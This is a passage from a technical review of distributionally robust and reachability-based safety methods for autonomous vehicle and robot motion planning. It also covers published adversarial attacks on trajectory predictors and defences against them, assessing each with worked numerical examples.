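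Fixed labels make sense when the perturbation represents sensor noise, since a measurement error doesn't change what the pedestrian does next. They make less sense when it represents a real difference in behaviour, because a person who stood closer to the road, or was already leaning forward, might well have done something else next. In their classification problem, Selvi and colleagues set a finite distance between different labels, so their ambiguity set allows some label changes.

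A penalty tuned by hand gives the Lagrangian form of DRO without a stated radius, and the same penalty can correspond to different radii depending on how the car behaves. Take the pedestrian example without recorded runners, with $\gamma = 60$. If the car keeps its speed, the adversary gains 90 by turning walkers into runners and is penalised only 60, so it turns them all and ends up at a distance of 0.08 from the data. If the car brakes, the adversary would gain only 15, so it stays at distance zero.

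Using a penalty instead of a fixed radius can also change the planner's decision. At $\gamma = 60$, the penalised values are 3.2 for keeping speed and 5 for braking, so the planner keeps its speed. With a fixed radius of 0.08, the values are 8 and 6.2, so it brakes.

During training, the radius also changes with the model's parameters. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and report the achieved radius $\hat\rho_n$ afterwards instead of prescribing $\rho$. Someone who needs a particular radius can minimise over $\gamma$ as well as $\theta$, but the optimal $\gamma$ may then fall below $L$, where the inner search is no longer guaranteed to find the maximum.

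A hard limit does give a stated radius, but in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which offers poor protection against having too little data. In the pedestrian example, the true distribution with its 2% of runners is only 0.04 from the recorded one in the ordinary Wasserstein distance. In the ∞-Wasserstein distance it is 1 away, and it would still be 1 away if only one pedestrian in a million ran. A limit large enough to include the true distribution would let the adversary turn every walker into a runner and every waiting pedestrian into a walker. Selvi and colleagues make the same point about classifiers and connect it with robust overfitting, in which a model resists attacks on its training examples but does much worse on new ones. They therefore combine the hard limit on each example, which guards against perturbed inputs, with an ordinary Wasserstein ball around the data, which guards against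 an unrepresentative sample.

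## Safety proofs for planners: worst-case sets and ambiguity sets

A bound on the average loss over many scenes doesn't show whether a particular manoeuvre is safe. Two approaches can give guarantees about the manoeuvre itself. The planner can ignore the forecast and treat other road users as opponents who may do anything within physical limits, or it can limit the risk under every distribution in an ambiguity set, which covers a stated radius around the forecast. When data are scarce, both approaches require almost the same caution.

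### Reachable sets and the game behind them

Suppose a person in the car's lane can walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction. After one second they could be anywhere in a disc with a radius of 2 metres. This disc is their forward reachable set for that moment, and a plan is safe if the car is outside the person's current set at every moment.

The same problem can be worked backward to find when it is too late to avoid a collision. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) defines the backward reachable tube as the set of starting states from which a disturbance can drive the system into an unsafe state within the time horizon, despite the best control. Finding this tube means solving a pursuit-evasion game. In *A Second-Order Reachable Sets Computation Scheme via a Cauchy-Type Variational Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs Equation*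 (2022), the pursuer steers the system towards the unsafe set and the evader steers it away. When a car plans around a person, the person is the pursuer and the car is the evader.

Let $g$ be the gap between them, $u$ the car's control, and $\vartheta$ the rule by which the person responds to it. The value function is the smallest gap that occurs up to time $T$ when both sides play as well as they can:

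$$V(x,t) = \inf_{\vartheta}\, \sup_{u}\, \min_{s \in [t,T]} g(s).$$

If $V$ is negative, the person can force a collision. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) points out that the rule $\vartheta$ may use the car's current control but not its later ones. A real pedestrian doesn't have access to the current control, so the result is conservative.

If the person walks straight towards the car, the game has a solution that fits on one line. Let the car have speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$, and let the person's top speed be $w$. Contact counts as a collision only while the car is moving, because otherwise a person could always force one by walking into a parked car. The car's best move is to brake fully at once, which gives

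$$V = g - \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{w v}{b}.$$

The first subtracted term is the braking distance, and the second is the distance the person covers before the car stops. At 10 m/s, with $b = 5$ m/s² and $w = 2$ m/s, these are 10 and 4 metres, so a gap of 20 metres leaves 6 metres to spare. If the car keeps its speed for half a second, the gap shrinks by 6 metres and $V$ falls to zero, so the car must then brake fully.

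For more complicated systems, a computer finds $V$ by working backwards from the end of the horizon with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation,

$$\min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d),\;\; g - V \Big\} = 0,$$

where $d$ is the opponent's action and $f$ gives the rate of change of the state. The braking formula satisfies this equation. Under full braking and full walking speed, the gap and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so $V$ stays constant.

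The planner can follow its forecast while $V$ is positive and must take the safe action only at the edge of the tube. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) calls the value function the least conservative safety certificate because it covers every state from which the system can stay safe.

On a road, the assumption most likely to fail is the limit on how other people behave. Suppose the car brakes at the last permitted moment, with a gap of 14 metres, but the person ahead is a cyclist riding the wrong way at 5 m/s. They collide after 1.2 seconds, while the car is still moving at 4.2 m/s.

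### A road that bends against the car

*Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving using an Adversarial Road Model* (Liniger and van Gool, 2020) treats the road beyond the planner's horizon as the adversary. The road's curvature $\kappa$ (one divided by the radius of the bend) can take any value between $-\kappa_{\max}$ and $\kappa_{\max}$. The car must stay in its lane forever while keeping its combined braking and cornering acceleration at or below $a_{\max} = 1.6$ m/s², a limit set partly for comfort.

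The state $z$ consists of the car's offset $d$ from the centre of the lane, its heading relative to the road and its speed $v$. This time the car has the informational advantage, since it chooses its steering after measuring the current curvature. This is realistic because a car's sensors can measure the road it is on.

To find the safe states, Liniger and van Gool start with the set $K^0$ of all states inside the lane and repeatedly delete those from which some curvature would force the car out of the remaining set:

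$$K^{n+1} = \{ z \in K^n : \text{for every } \kappa, \text{ some control leads to a state in } K^n \}.$$

On a three-dimensional grid of about 1.1 million states, this took between 15 and 136 seconds for each value of $\kappa_{\max}$. Adding another car's position and speed at the same resolution would bring the grid to over a trillion states. This growth illustrates why *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes reachability analysis as rigorous but computationally demanding in high dimensions.

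Liniger and van Gool also prove that a simple formula gives a smaller safe set. A car driving parallel to the road is safe if

$$v \le \sqrt{\frac{a_{\max}\,(1 - |d\,\kappa_{\max}|)}{\kappa_{\max}}}.$$

The proof is that a car steering to match the bend keeps the same offset, heading and speed, and the formula keeps its cornering acceleration within the limit. In the centre of the lane, the permitted speed is 4 m/s if the tightest possible bend has a radius of 10 metres, and 12.6 m/s if that radius is 100 metres.

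The planner requires every plan to end in this safe set. Liniger and van Gool tested it in simulation on a city road and a country road, with a horizon of 2 seconds. With the same horizon and acceleration limit, the common alternative of requiring every plan to end at a standstill would cap the speed at 3.2 m/s. Always assuming the tightest bend would cap it at about 8 m/s. The planner avoided both limits by taking $\kappa_{\max}$ from the road just ahead, over 1.5 times the distance it would need to stop from the end of its horizon.

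This let the car drive at useful speeds, though it braked earlier than planners with horizons of 9 to 14 seconds. Each planning step on the country road took 0.04 seconds, compared to 0.43 seconds with the long horizon.

However, the adaptive limit weakens the proof because the planner smooths $\kappa_{\max}$ over time, so the value in use can briefly be too low when a sharp bend comes into view. On a real road, the adaptive limit would also depend on an accurate map or camera, and the cornering limit would depend on enough grip. The simulations included no other road users.

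### Why the sets grow, and how a robot keeps moving

A pedestrian with maximum speed $w$ can reach a disc of area $\pi w^2 t^2$ within time $t$. At 2 m/s, this area is 13 square metres after one second and 452 after six. *Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods based on bounded disturbances often become overly conservative when the possible disturbances are large.

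In a crowd, the discs merge. If people stand 4 metres apart in a square grid, their discs cover the whole area after 1.4 seconds, so a planner with a longer horizon has no permitted position left. Even standing still breaks the rule, because someone could walk into the robot.

One reply is to look less far ahead and always keep a fallback manoeuvre. The planner accepts a plan only if it ends in a stop and the robot stays outside everyone's reachable set until then. If the next planning attempt fails, the robot follows the rest of the old plan and stops. A delivery robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs one second to stop. At that point the discs in the grid only just touch, and the centre of each square of four people is still 0.8 metres from the nearest disc. A small robot can therefore stop there safely, but a car at 10 m/s needs two seconds, so it can't. The fallback also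 relies on the rule that contact with a stationary robot doesn't count.

Vaskov, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model*, save time during the drive by computing beforehand the set of places the car could end up while following each of a family of trajectories. The planner then only has to rule out trajectories whose sets touch an obstacle. In a detailed simulation of a passenger car, this produced safe plans in real time at up to 15 m/s on a two-lane road with randomly placed obstacles, which the car detected only when they came within sensor range.

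Engineers can also shrink the sets by learning the limits from data, for instance by taking the highest speed among 999 recorded pedestrians as the limit. If all pedestrians are independent draws from the same population, the next one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faster than all of them, and a car in a city can pass thousands of pedestrians in a day. The guarantee becomes statistical, which raises the possibility of constraining the probability of harm directly.

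### A Wasserstein planner, step by step

Astghik Hakobyan and Insoon Yang proposed such a planner in 2020, in *Wasserstein distributionally robust motion control for collision avoidance using conditional value-at-risk*. Figueiredo and colleagues describe an early version of their method as model predictive control with Wasserstein balls centred on samples of obstacle motion. *Learning-based distributionally robust motion control with Gaussian processes* (2020) and *Distributionally robust risk map for learning-based motion planning and control* (2021) extended the idea to forecasts from Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions. The risk map gives the worst-case CVaR of a collision with the most dangerous obstacle at each location, and the planner must keep this value below a tolerance.

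*Wasserstein distributionally robust risk-constrained iterative MPC for motion planning* (Zolanvari and Cherukuri, 2023) describes a complete planner of this type. A robot drives repeatedly from the same start to the same goal, past a square obstacle that moves at random around a fixed point. At each step the robot records the obstacle's displacement $\hat w_i$. The planner gives all $N$ recorded displacements equal weight and centers a Wasserstein ball $\mathcal{B}_\theta$ of radius $\theta$ on the resulting distribution.

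For a robot position $x$ and an obstacle displacement $w$, the loss is the shortfall from a required clearance,

$$h(x,w) = d_{\min} - \text{dist}(x, \mathcal{O}_w),$$

where $\mathcal{O}_w$ is the area the obstacle occupies. The planner accepts a position only if

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{B}_\theta} \text{CVaR}^Q_\beta\big[h(x,W)\big] \le 0.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the clearance averaged over the worst 5% of outcomes must be at least $d_{\min}$ under every distribution in the ball. This also keeps the probability of a clearance below $d_{\min}$ to at most 5%.

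Substituting the formula for CVaR and applying Wasserstein duality gives a sufficient condition with one search per sample:

$$\inf_{z,\;\lambda \ge 0} \; z + \frac{1}{\beta}\Big\{ \lambda\theta + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \sup_{w} \big[ \max(0,\, h(x,w) - z) - \lambda \lVert w - \hat w_i \rVert \big] \Big\} \le 0.$$

For an obstacle with straight sides, Zolanvari and Cherukuri replace each inner search with a few inequalities. An ordinary solver can handle the resulting problem, though it is non-convex and grows with every sample.

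A simpler bound makes the effect of the radius easier to see. Moving the obstacle by one centimetre changes the clearance by at most one centimetre. At a price of $\lambda = 1$ the adversary therefore gains nothing by moving a sample, and the condition reduces to

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta\text{ of the recorded samples} + \frac{\theta}{\beta} \le 0.$$

The adversary does the most damage by moving only the worst 5% of outcomes, which lets it shift each of them by up to $20\theta$. A radius $\theta$ of one centimetre therefore adds 20 centimetres to the required clearance.

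The planner looks 11 steps ahead, and every plan must end at a state that the robot visited safely on an earlier run. The first path must be safe for every possible position of the obstacle. Later runs can try shorter paths, and the planner discards old paths that are too risky given new samples. If the ball contains the true distribution with probability $\zeta$, the planner always has a permitted plan, and each visited state meets the risk limit with probability at least $\zeta$.

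To cut computing time, Zolanvari and Cherukuri propose two approximations. The first groups the samples into five clusters and enlarges the radius by the greatest distance between any sample and its cluster centre. The second computes before each run how far each side of the obstacle could shift outwards under the worst-case CVaR. The robot must then stay beyond at least one of the shifted sides, and the size of this constraint doesn't depend on the number of samples.

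In a simulation with 20 runs per method, both approximations were much faster than the full formulation. Shifting the sides was slightly faster than clustering and gave the lowest-cost paths. Zolanvari and Cherukuri show the times only in a chart and give no collision rates.

Both approximations kept the robot close to its cautious first path. For clustering, the size of the margin $\theta/\beta$ may explain this. If one sample lies 0.05 units from its cluster centre, the margin grows by one unit, but the obstacle can move only within a range of 0.9 units along each axis. The planner then has to allow for almost every position the obstacle could take.

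### How many samples a guarantee needs

Everything depends on whether the ball contains the true distribution. Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, derive a sufficient radius for independent samples whose possible values span a diameter $\phi$. It has two terms:

$$\varepsilon = (\text{a bound on the average sampling error}) + \phi\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta_2)}{2N}}.$$

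Here $\beta_2$ is the permitted chance that the second term is too small. For a pedestrian whose possible positions one second ahead span 4 metres, the second term alone gives the values below at $\beta_2 = 0.05$. The extra clearance is again calculated for CVaR over the worst 5%.

| Independent samples | Radius, at least | Extra clearance $\varepsilon/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 m | 9.8 m |
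| 600 | 0.20 m | 4.0 m |
| 10,000 | 0.05 m | 1.0 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 m | 0.1 m |

The pedestrian can't be more than 4 metres from any sampled position. With fewer than about 600 samples, the adversary can therefore move the worst 5% of outcomes anywhere in the reachable disc, and the risk constraint becomes the worst-case constraint. This threshold doesn't depend on the pedestrian's speed limit, because $\phi$ cancels out. A sharper formula for the ambiguity set's radius would lower the threshold, while averaging over only the worst 1% of outcomes would raise it to about 15,000 samples.

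In practice, researchers often choose a much smaller radius. Zolanvari and Cherukuri used 0.001 and started with 15 samples, but a ball that small can't contain the true distribution in their simulation. Discs with a radius of 0.03 around the 15 samples hold at most about 30% of the obstacle's probability. About 70% or more is outside the discs, so the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the true distribution is at least 0.02. By the same reasoning, a radius of 0.001 would need more than 6,000 samples. The theorem is correct, but its main assumption fails in the accompanying experiment.

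Samples collected on a road are also unlikely to be independent. Tracking one pedestrian for a minute at ten positions a second gives 600 measurements of one person with one destination. People who cross in a group, or who all hurry because it is raining, also provide fewer independent samples than their number suggests.

### A clearance margin, tested on a real quadcopter

Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *DR2-MPPI*, use the extra clearance directly, which avoids solving an optimisation problem for each sample. Hakobyan is one of the co-authors. Their planner builds on model predictive path integral control, which simulates many random variations of the current plan and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower cost. For each obstacle and each future moment, it calculates

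$$\text{CVaR of the forecast samples} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta^{1/p}}$$

and penalises variations in which this exceeds a threshold. The order $p$ specifies which Wasserstein distance defines the ball. For the worst 5%, the radius is multiplied by 20 if $p = 1$ and by about 4.5 if $p = 2$. The lower multiplier isn't free, since the distance with $p = 2$ gives long moves more weight and a given distribution can therefore need a larger radius.

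Beklaryan and colleagues prove that the expression is an upper bound on the worst-case CVaR for obstacles that can both move and turn. Their loss also keeps rising as the robot and obstacle overlap more deeply, whereas the clearance that Zolanvari and Cherukuri use stays at zero once the two touch.

The planner collided in none of 100 simulated runs with a ground vehicle and in one of 100 with a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter. Its average planning time was close to that of ordinary path integral control. In five flights with a real Crazyflie, it was the only configuration tested that had no collisions. These flights show that the method runs on hardware, but they are weak evidence of its safety, because a true collision rate of up to 45% per flight would be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level.

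Beklaryan and colleagues chose the radii by experiment and do not claim that the balls contain the true distributions. The planner also enforces the risk limit only through a penalty, so it can exceed the limit when the alternatives score worse overall. These trials therefore support the extra clearance as a practical safety margin but do not test the guarantee.

### Unknown disturbances to the robot's own motion

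The robot's own position can also be uncertain, for example because of wind or wheel slip. Gracia and colleagues plan for a robot with linear dynamics that moves among fixed obstacles and is subject to disturbances with an unknown distribution. They use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a collision instead of averaging the worst losses.

Some earlier planners used a moment ambiguity set, which contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance, including some extreme ones. To keep the probability of crossing a straight wall below 1% for all of them, the robot's average position must be about 10 standard deviations from the wall, compared with 2.3 for a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the clearance is one metre instead of 23 centimetres. Once the mean and covariance are known, more data can't reduce this clearance, because the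 set doesn't shrink.

Gracia and colleagues instead build Wasserstein balls from recorded trajectories. A feedback controller steers the robot back towards its planned path, and in a linear system the remaining error doesn't depend on the path. They can therefore learn a sequence of balls for the error once, before planning, and shift it along any candidate path.

To check a position, the planner takes the samples closest to an obstacle and moves them into the obstacle until the budget runs out, as in the earlier near-miss example. This gives the exact worst case over the ball. A quicker, more conservative check encloses most of the probability in a circle and tests whether the circle touches an obstacle. In the "adaptive check" in the table below, the planner starts with the circle and uses past experience to choose when to run the exact calculation as well.

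The simulated tests allowed 300 seconds for each of 100 attempts. Each entry gives the share of attempts that found a valid path, followed by the mean time those attempts took.

| Scene and noise | Moment set | Moment set, risk divided by obstacle | Wasserstein, circle check | Wasserstein, adaptive check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles, normal | 100%, 0.01 s | 100%, 1.40 s | 100%, 0.01 s | 100%, 4.52 s |
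| Random obstacles, normal | 13%, 0.88 s | 25%, 0.98 s | 75%, 3.82 s | 81%, 15.29 s |
| Passage of width 0.3, normal | 0% | 0% | 100%, 0.28 s | 100%, 24.25 s |
| Passage of width 0.18, normal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97%, 83.80 s |
| Random obstacles, not normal | 3%, 0.18 s | 9%, 1.79 s | 60%, 2.22 s | 76%, 14.47 s |
| Passage of width 0.3, not normal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33%, 90.91 s |

The failures in this table are not crashes but cases where the planner found no path, because the moment sets ruled out passages that the robot could have used. When Gracia and colleagues simulated the paths their planner found, 99–100% of the trips succeeded. They give the required probability of safety as 0.01, which would permit almost any plan, so they presumably mean an allowed collision risk of 1%.

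These results used 100 million recorded trajectories. A simulator can produce that many, but a physical robot recording one per second would need more than three years. The proof also assumes that the random disturbance at each step is independent of the others. On a road, this assumption would probably be the first to fail, because a wet surface or a steady crosswind affects the car the same way for minutes at a time.

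Figueiredo and colleagues extend the approach to nonlinear dynamics, where the error does depend on the planned path. Their planner carries the ball forward from step to step. If two nearby states can move apart by a factor of at most $L$ in one step, the radius also grows by at most that factor (before the new disturbance is added):

$$\varepsilon_{k+1} \le L\, \varepsilon_k .$$

For the simulated tractor and trailer, $L$ is about 1.21 and a plan takes about 90 steps, so the bound would grow by a factor of more than 20 million. The planner therefore stops at intervals and learns a new, smaller ball from simulated trajectories that follow the plan up to that point. Here it did this about ten times per plan.

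With this relearning, the planner found a valid path in all 20 attempts on each of five simulated problems. Mean times ranged from 0.08 seconds for a simple two-dimensional system to 55.5 seconds for the tractor and trailer, not counting a preliminary search for a reference path. Without relearning, the planner never succeeded. A competing method that tracks 1,000 simulated particles succeeded in 85%, 80% and 100% of attempts on three of the problems and failed on the other two. Figueiredo and colleagues then ran each finished plan 5,000 times in simulation and saw no collisions.

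The disturbances in these tests were tiny. In one maze, the walls were 0.12 units thick and the random position error had a standard deviation of 0.00001 units per step. The method also needs a tight value for $L$. When Figueiredo and colleagues used a looser bound of 1.65 for the tractor and trailer, the success rate fell to 5%.

Both planners limit the risk at each step rather than over the whole trip. Figueiredo and colleagues allow a 5% collision probability per step, which adds up to more than 100% over 90 steps. The proof therefore gives no useful limit on the chance of a collision during the trip, although no collisions occurred in the simulations.

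### When people react to the robot

Most of these risk constraints use the same forecast distribution for every plan the planner compares. But pedestrians who waited when cars kept their speed in the recordings may step out when a car slows down.

Beklaryan and colleagues list unmodelled interactions as a source of forecast error. A larger ball can in principle allow for them, but it may have to be very large. Suppose that slowing down raises the share of pedestrians who step out from 2% to 30%, and that stepping out moves a person 2 metres. The true distribution is then 0.56 metres from the recorded one. With CVaR over the worst 5%, a ball large enough to include it adds 11 metres of clearance, which again amounts to avoiding everywhere the pedestrian could go.

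A reachable set already covers other people's reactions, since it contains every response within the assumed limits. For the same reason, a planner that uses one can't count on anyone giving way. At a busy junction, the car has to wait for a gap that would be safe even if every other driver tried to hit it.

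## Tests on recorded traffic: predictors trained on perturbed histories

A car that counts on others to give way must forecast what they will do from how it has seen them move. In 2022 researchers showed that small changes to this motion history could cause large forecasting errors. They then tried to prevent the errors by training predictors on altered histories. Nearly all the tests use recorded traffic and measure error in metres, and only a few include a planner.

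### How a neighbouring car can mislead the forecast

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined a hostile driver who follows a computed path close to a self-driving car. To find such a path, they took a recorded history $X$ with future $Y$ and searched for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(M_\theta(X + \delta),\, Y\big) \quad \text{within physical limits},$$

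where $D$ is the ADE, the FDE, or the average error in one direction. An attacker who wants to fake a lane change to the left, for example, would maximise the error to the left.

Two limits are meant to keep the path plausible. No position may move by more than one metre, because a car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has one metre to spare on each side. Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration must stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the data. If a step of the search breaks a limit, the program shrinks the whole perturbation until it meets both limits.

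Across ten combinations of predictor and data set, the attack raised the ADE by 167% and the final error by 150% on average. In 62% of attacks, the average deviation exceeded half a lane width. Even with shifts of at most 20 centimetres, the ADE on one data set rose by 86%. A search that used only the predictor's outputs was about as effective, so the attacker doesn't need to know the predictor's parameters.

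One example shows how this could cause a crash. A car drives straight ahead beside the self-driving car. After changes of up to half a metre in its path, the predictor forecasts that it will move left into the self-driving car's lane. The self-driving car would then brake at 12 m/s², harder than its software allows in normal driving, and a car behind might hit it.

### Could anyone drive the altered path?

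A prediction error matters less if no real car could have produced the history that caused it. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that the limits Zhang and colleagues took from the data were too loose. Some recorded accelerations in nuScenes exceed 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage, probably because calculating acceleration from position magnifies small position errors.

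AdvDO therefore alters the car's controls instead of its positions. A simple vehicle model converts acceleration $a$ and path curvature $\kappa$ into speed $v$, heading $\psi$ and position $p$:

$$v^{t+1} = v^t + a^t \Delta t, \qquad \psi^{t+1} = \psi^t + v^t \kappa^t \Delta t, \qquad p^{t+1} = p^t + v^t (\cos\psi^t, \sin\psi^t)\, \Delta t .$$

Every step is differentiable, so the search can calculate how a small change in steering or braking would affect the forecast error. It maximises that error, with penalties for exceeding physical limits, straying more than about a metre from the original path or coming too close to other cars. Because nuScenes gives positions only twice a second, AdvDO first reconstructs a finer path between them. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the resulting paths and, on average, judged that about two broke traffic rules.

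Realistic limits on acceleration and curvature greatly weakened the original attack by Zhang and colleagues. Against AgentFormer, a predictor from 2021, the attack raised the ADE from 1.83 to 2.34 metres without the limits, but only to 1.88 metres with them. AdvDO raised it to 3.39 metres within such limits, so realistic attacks can still do harm, but they need a better search than the original one.

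However, AdvDO could change the car's position and speed at the moment of the forecast. When Cao and colleagues held this present state fixed instead of the state at the start of the history, the error fell to 2.23 metres. About three quarters of the added error therefore depended on changing the present state, and the recorded future may not be a possible continuation from the changed state.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) made this objection explicit. An attack can alter a car's approach to a left turn so much that the car can no longer make the turn. If the predictor then forecasts that the car won't turn left, it is correct, but the test counts this as an error because the recorded car did turn.

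Their attack changes the controls for both the past and the future. The altered future must stay close to the recorded path, which the search enforces by adding a penalty

$$-\ln(d_{\max} - d)$$

for a deviation of $d$. The penalty grows without limit as $d$ approaches the maximum of 0.9 metres. They tested it on 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator, using the predictor Trajectron++. Both the history and the forecast lasted 1.2 seconds.

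| What the attack could change | ADE | Average acceleration in the altered history |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² |
| Past positions, with limits from the data | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² |
| Past controls | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls, with the future kept close to the recording | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

An acceleration of 49 m/s² is about five times that of gravity. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the limits taken from the data failed partly because the simulator recordings included crashes. The gap may therefore be smaller on other data. The last two rows don't have this problem, and in them, requiring a possible future removed about 85% of the added error.

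Unrealistic attacks also make poor training data. In the AdvDO experiments, training AgentFormer against the original attack by Zhang and colleagues raised its error under that attack from 2.34 to 2.72 metres. Training against AdvDO's paths lowered the error under AdvDO from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, but raised the miss rate on unaltered data from 28% to 35%. This loss of accuracy was one of the problems later work tried to solve.

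### Why plain min-max training fails on generative predictors

In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for the reasons. Their method, RobustTraj, starts from the usual min-max problem with a hard limit $\varepsilon$ on how far each position can be moved. AgentFormer and many other predictors complicate this problem because they generate several futures at random. Such a predictor encodes the history as a summary $f(X)$, then draws a random code $Z$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(X)$ and turns $Z$ and the summary into a forecast. The same car might turn left in the forecast from one draw and go straight in the forecast from another.

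This randomness disrupts the adversary's search. Suppose the first draw of $Z$ gives a left turn, so the gradient step pushes that left turn further from the truth. The next draw gives a car going straight on, and the gradient points in a different direction. The steps partly cancel and the search ends with a weak perturbation, so the predictor learns to resist only weak perturbations.

RobustTraj removes the randomness during the attack by always using the mean code:

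$$\delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\lVert \hat Y(Z, X+\delta) - Y \big\rVert^2, \qquad Z = \mu(X + \delta).$$

The forecast is now a deterministic function of the history, so repeated gradient steps optimize the same objective. The predictor still samples random codes when it makes its actual forecasts.

A stronger adversary creates another difficulty because its perturbations change whenever the predictor does. Nothing limits how much a small change in the history can alter the summary $f(X)$, so the summary can become too noisy to be useful. The predictor may then lower its training loss by ignoring the history and forecasting from the random code alone. For a car approaching a junction, it would predict the same range of futures whether the car was braking or speeding up.

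Cao and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. They gave a generative model the top-left quarter of a digit and trained it to draw the rest. The drawing depended on that quarter after ordinary training, but a model trained with adversarial noise drew the same digit for a given random code, whichever quarter it received.

To keep the history useful, RobustTraj adds two terms to the training loss:

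$$\min_\theta \; L(X+\delta, Y) + L(X, Y) + \beta\, \big\lVert f(X+\delta) - f(X) \big\rVert .$$

The term $L(X,Y)$ is the ordinary loss on the unaltered recording, which doesn't change as the adversary does. The last term is a regulariser that penalises the predictor when a perturbation changes its summary. (Because the adversary and the predictor use different losses, the equivalence with a Wasserstein ball holds only approximately.)

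Cao and colleagues also added artificial training examples. They used a vehicle model like AdvDO's to shift recorded paths forwards, backwards, left or right while keeping cars in their lanes and apart from each other. They expected the more varied driving to reduce overfitting to the perturbed recordings.

### What RobustTraj achieved on nuScenes

The main test allowed the adversary to move each past position by up to 0.5 metres and scored the best of five forecasts. Under attack, AgentFormer's ADE was 5.09 metres after ordinary training, 3.81 after plain adversarial training and 2.73 after RobustTraj. On unaltered data, the errors were 1.86, 2.52 and 1.91 metres respectively. Compared with ordinary training, RobustTraj cut the error under attack by 46% and raised the error on unaltered data by less than 3%.

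These results cover only the predictors available at the time, and forecasts under attack were still poor. The miss rate under attack fell from 66% to 46%, compared with 29% on clean data.

Cao and colleagues also added the components one at a time, using a smaller version of AgentFormer without map data.

| Training | Clean ADE, 0.5 m setting | Robust ADE, 0.5 m | Robust ADE, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
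| Ordinary | 2.05 | 6.86 | 11.53 |
| Plain adversarial | 2.75 | 5.44 | 9.20 |
| Deterministic attack | 2.61 | 3.88 | 4.35 |
| With the regulariser | 2.29 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| With the clean loss as well | 2.23 | 3.71 | 3.83 |
| With artificial examples as well | 2.14 | 3.69 | 3.82 |

At 0.5 metres, the deterministic attack accounts for 94% of the total reduction in robust error. The later components mostly recover lost clean accuracy. A better search for the worst perturbation therefore improved robustness more than all of Cao and colleagues' additions to the predictor's loss.

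But the main test limited only how far each position could move. The histories contain two positions a second, so shifting them alternately half a metre forwards and backwards adds an acceleration of 8 m/s², about as much as an emergency stop. A limit of one metre allows 16 m/s². Much of the error in the main test may therefore come from histories that no car could produce.

The researchers also ran the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which has some physical limits. At 0.5 metres it raised the ordinary AgentFormer's error to only 2.62 metres. RobustTraj lowered this to 2.14 metres, an 18% reduction compared with 46% under the stronger attack. Plain adversarial training gave 2.86 metres, which was worse than no defence.

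### Using the meaning of a manoeuvre

A defence can also use the information a history contains about what a driver is doing. In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) assigned meanings to parts of the predictor's internal summary. One number represents time headway, the time between two successive cars passing the same point. Three categories represent the sideways manoeuvre: going straight, moving or turning left, and moving or turning right. The remaining numbers have no assigned meaning.

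In some recordings, a program can label these parts. It can calculate the headway if there is a car in front, and label the manoeuvre if the driver clearly turns. During adversarial training, the predictor must recover both the correct labels and the future path from the altered history. If the attack makes it mistake a left turn for going straight, training gives the label error extra weight. Where no label exists, the method pushes each part of the summary towards a realistic distribution, such as the headways found in ordinary traffic.

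Jiao and colleagues tested this on three collections of recorded driving, with shifts of up to one metre. On Argoverse 1, the ADE under attack was 5.17 metres for the original predictor, 3.79 after standard adversarial training and 3.51 with the new method. The advantage was larger for attacks that pushed the forecast forwards, with errors of 3.78, 2.44 and 1.76 metres. Over all data sets and attack types, the method reduced errors by 26% to 73% compared with the original predictor. (The paper gives the lower end as 32%, but its ApolloScape results for ADE include a reduction of 26%.)

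Error on clean data rose from 1.43 to 1.75 metres on Argoverse 1 and from 0.79 to 1.20 metres on Argoverse 2. Mixing clean and attacked scenes during training made this increase smaller but also reduced robustness somewhat. On Argoverse 1, the mixed version had an ADE of 1.64 metres on clean data and 3.73 metres under attack, almost the same as standard adversarial training.

The most useful result is that the new method had a lower error than standard adversarial training under an attack whose goal the predictor had not met in training. After training against general displacement errors, its error under the forwards attack was 1.45 metres, compared with 2.66 metres for standard adversarial training. A version without labels reached 1.49 metres, so most of the improvement came from dividing the summary into parts and shaping their distributions.

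A predictor still made larger errors when it was trained against a different goal from the attacker's. Under the general attack, a predictor trained only against sideways errors had an ADE of 4.02 metres, compared with 3.24 metres for one trained against that attack.

### Defences from 2026: averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing doesn't require adversarial training. It adds random noise to the history many times and averages the forecasts:

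$$g(X) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} M_\theta(X + \epsilon_i).$$

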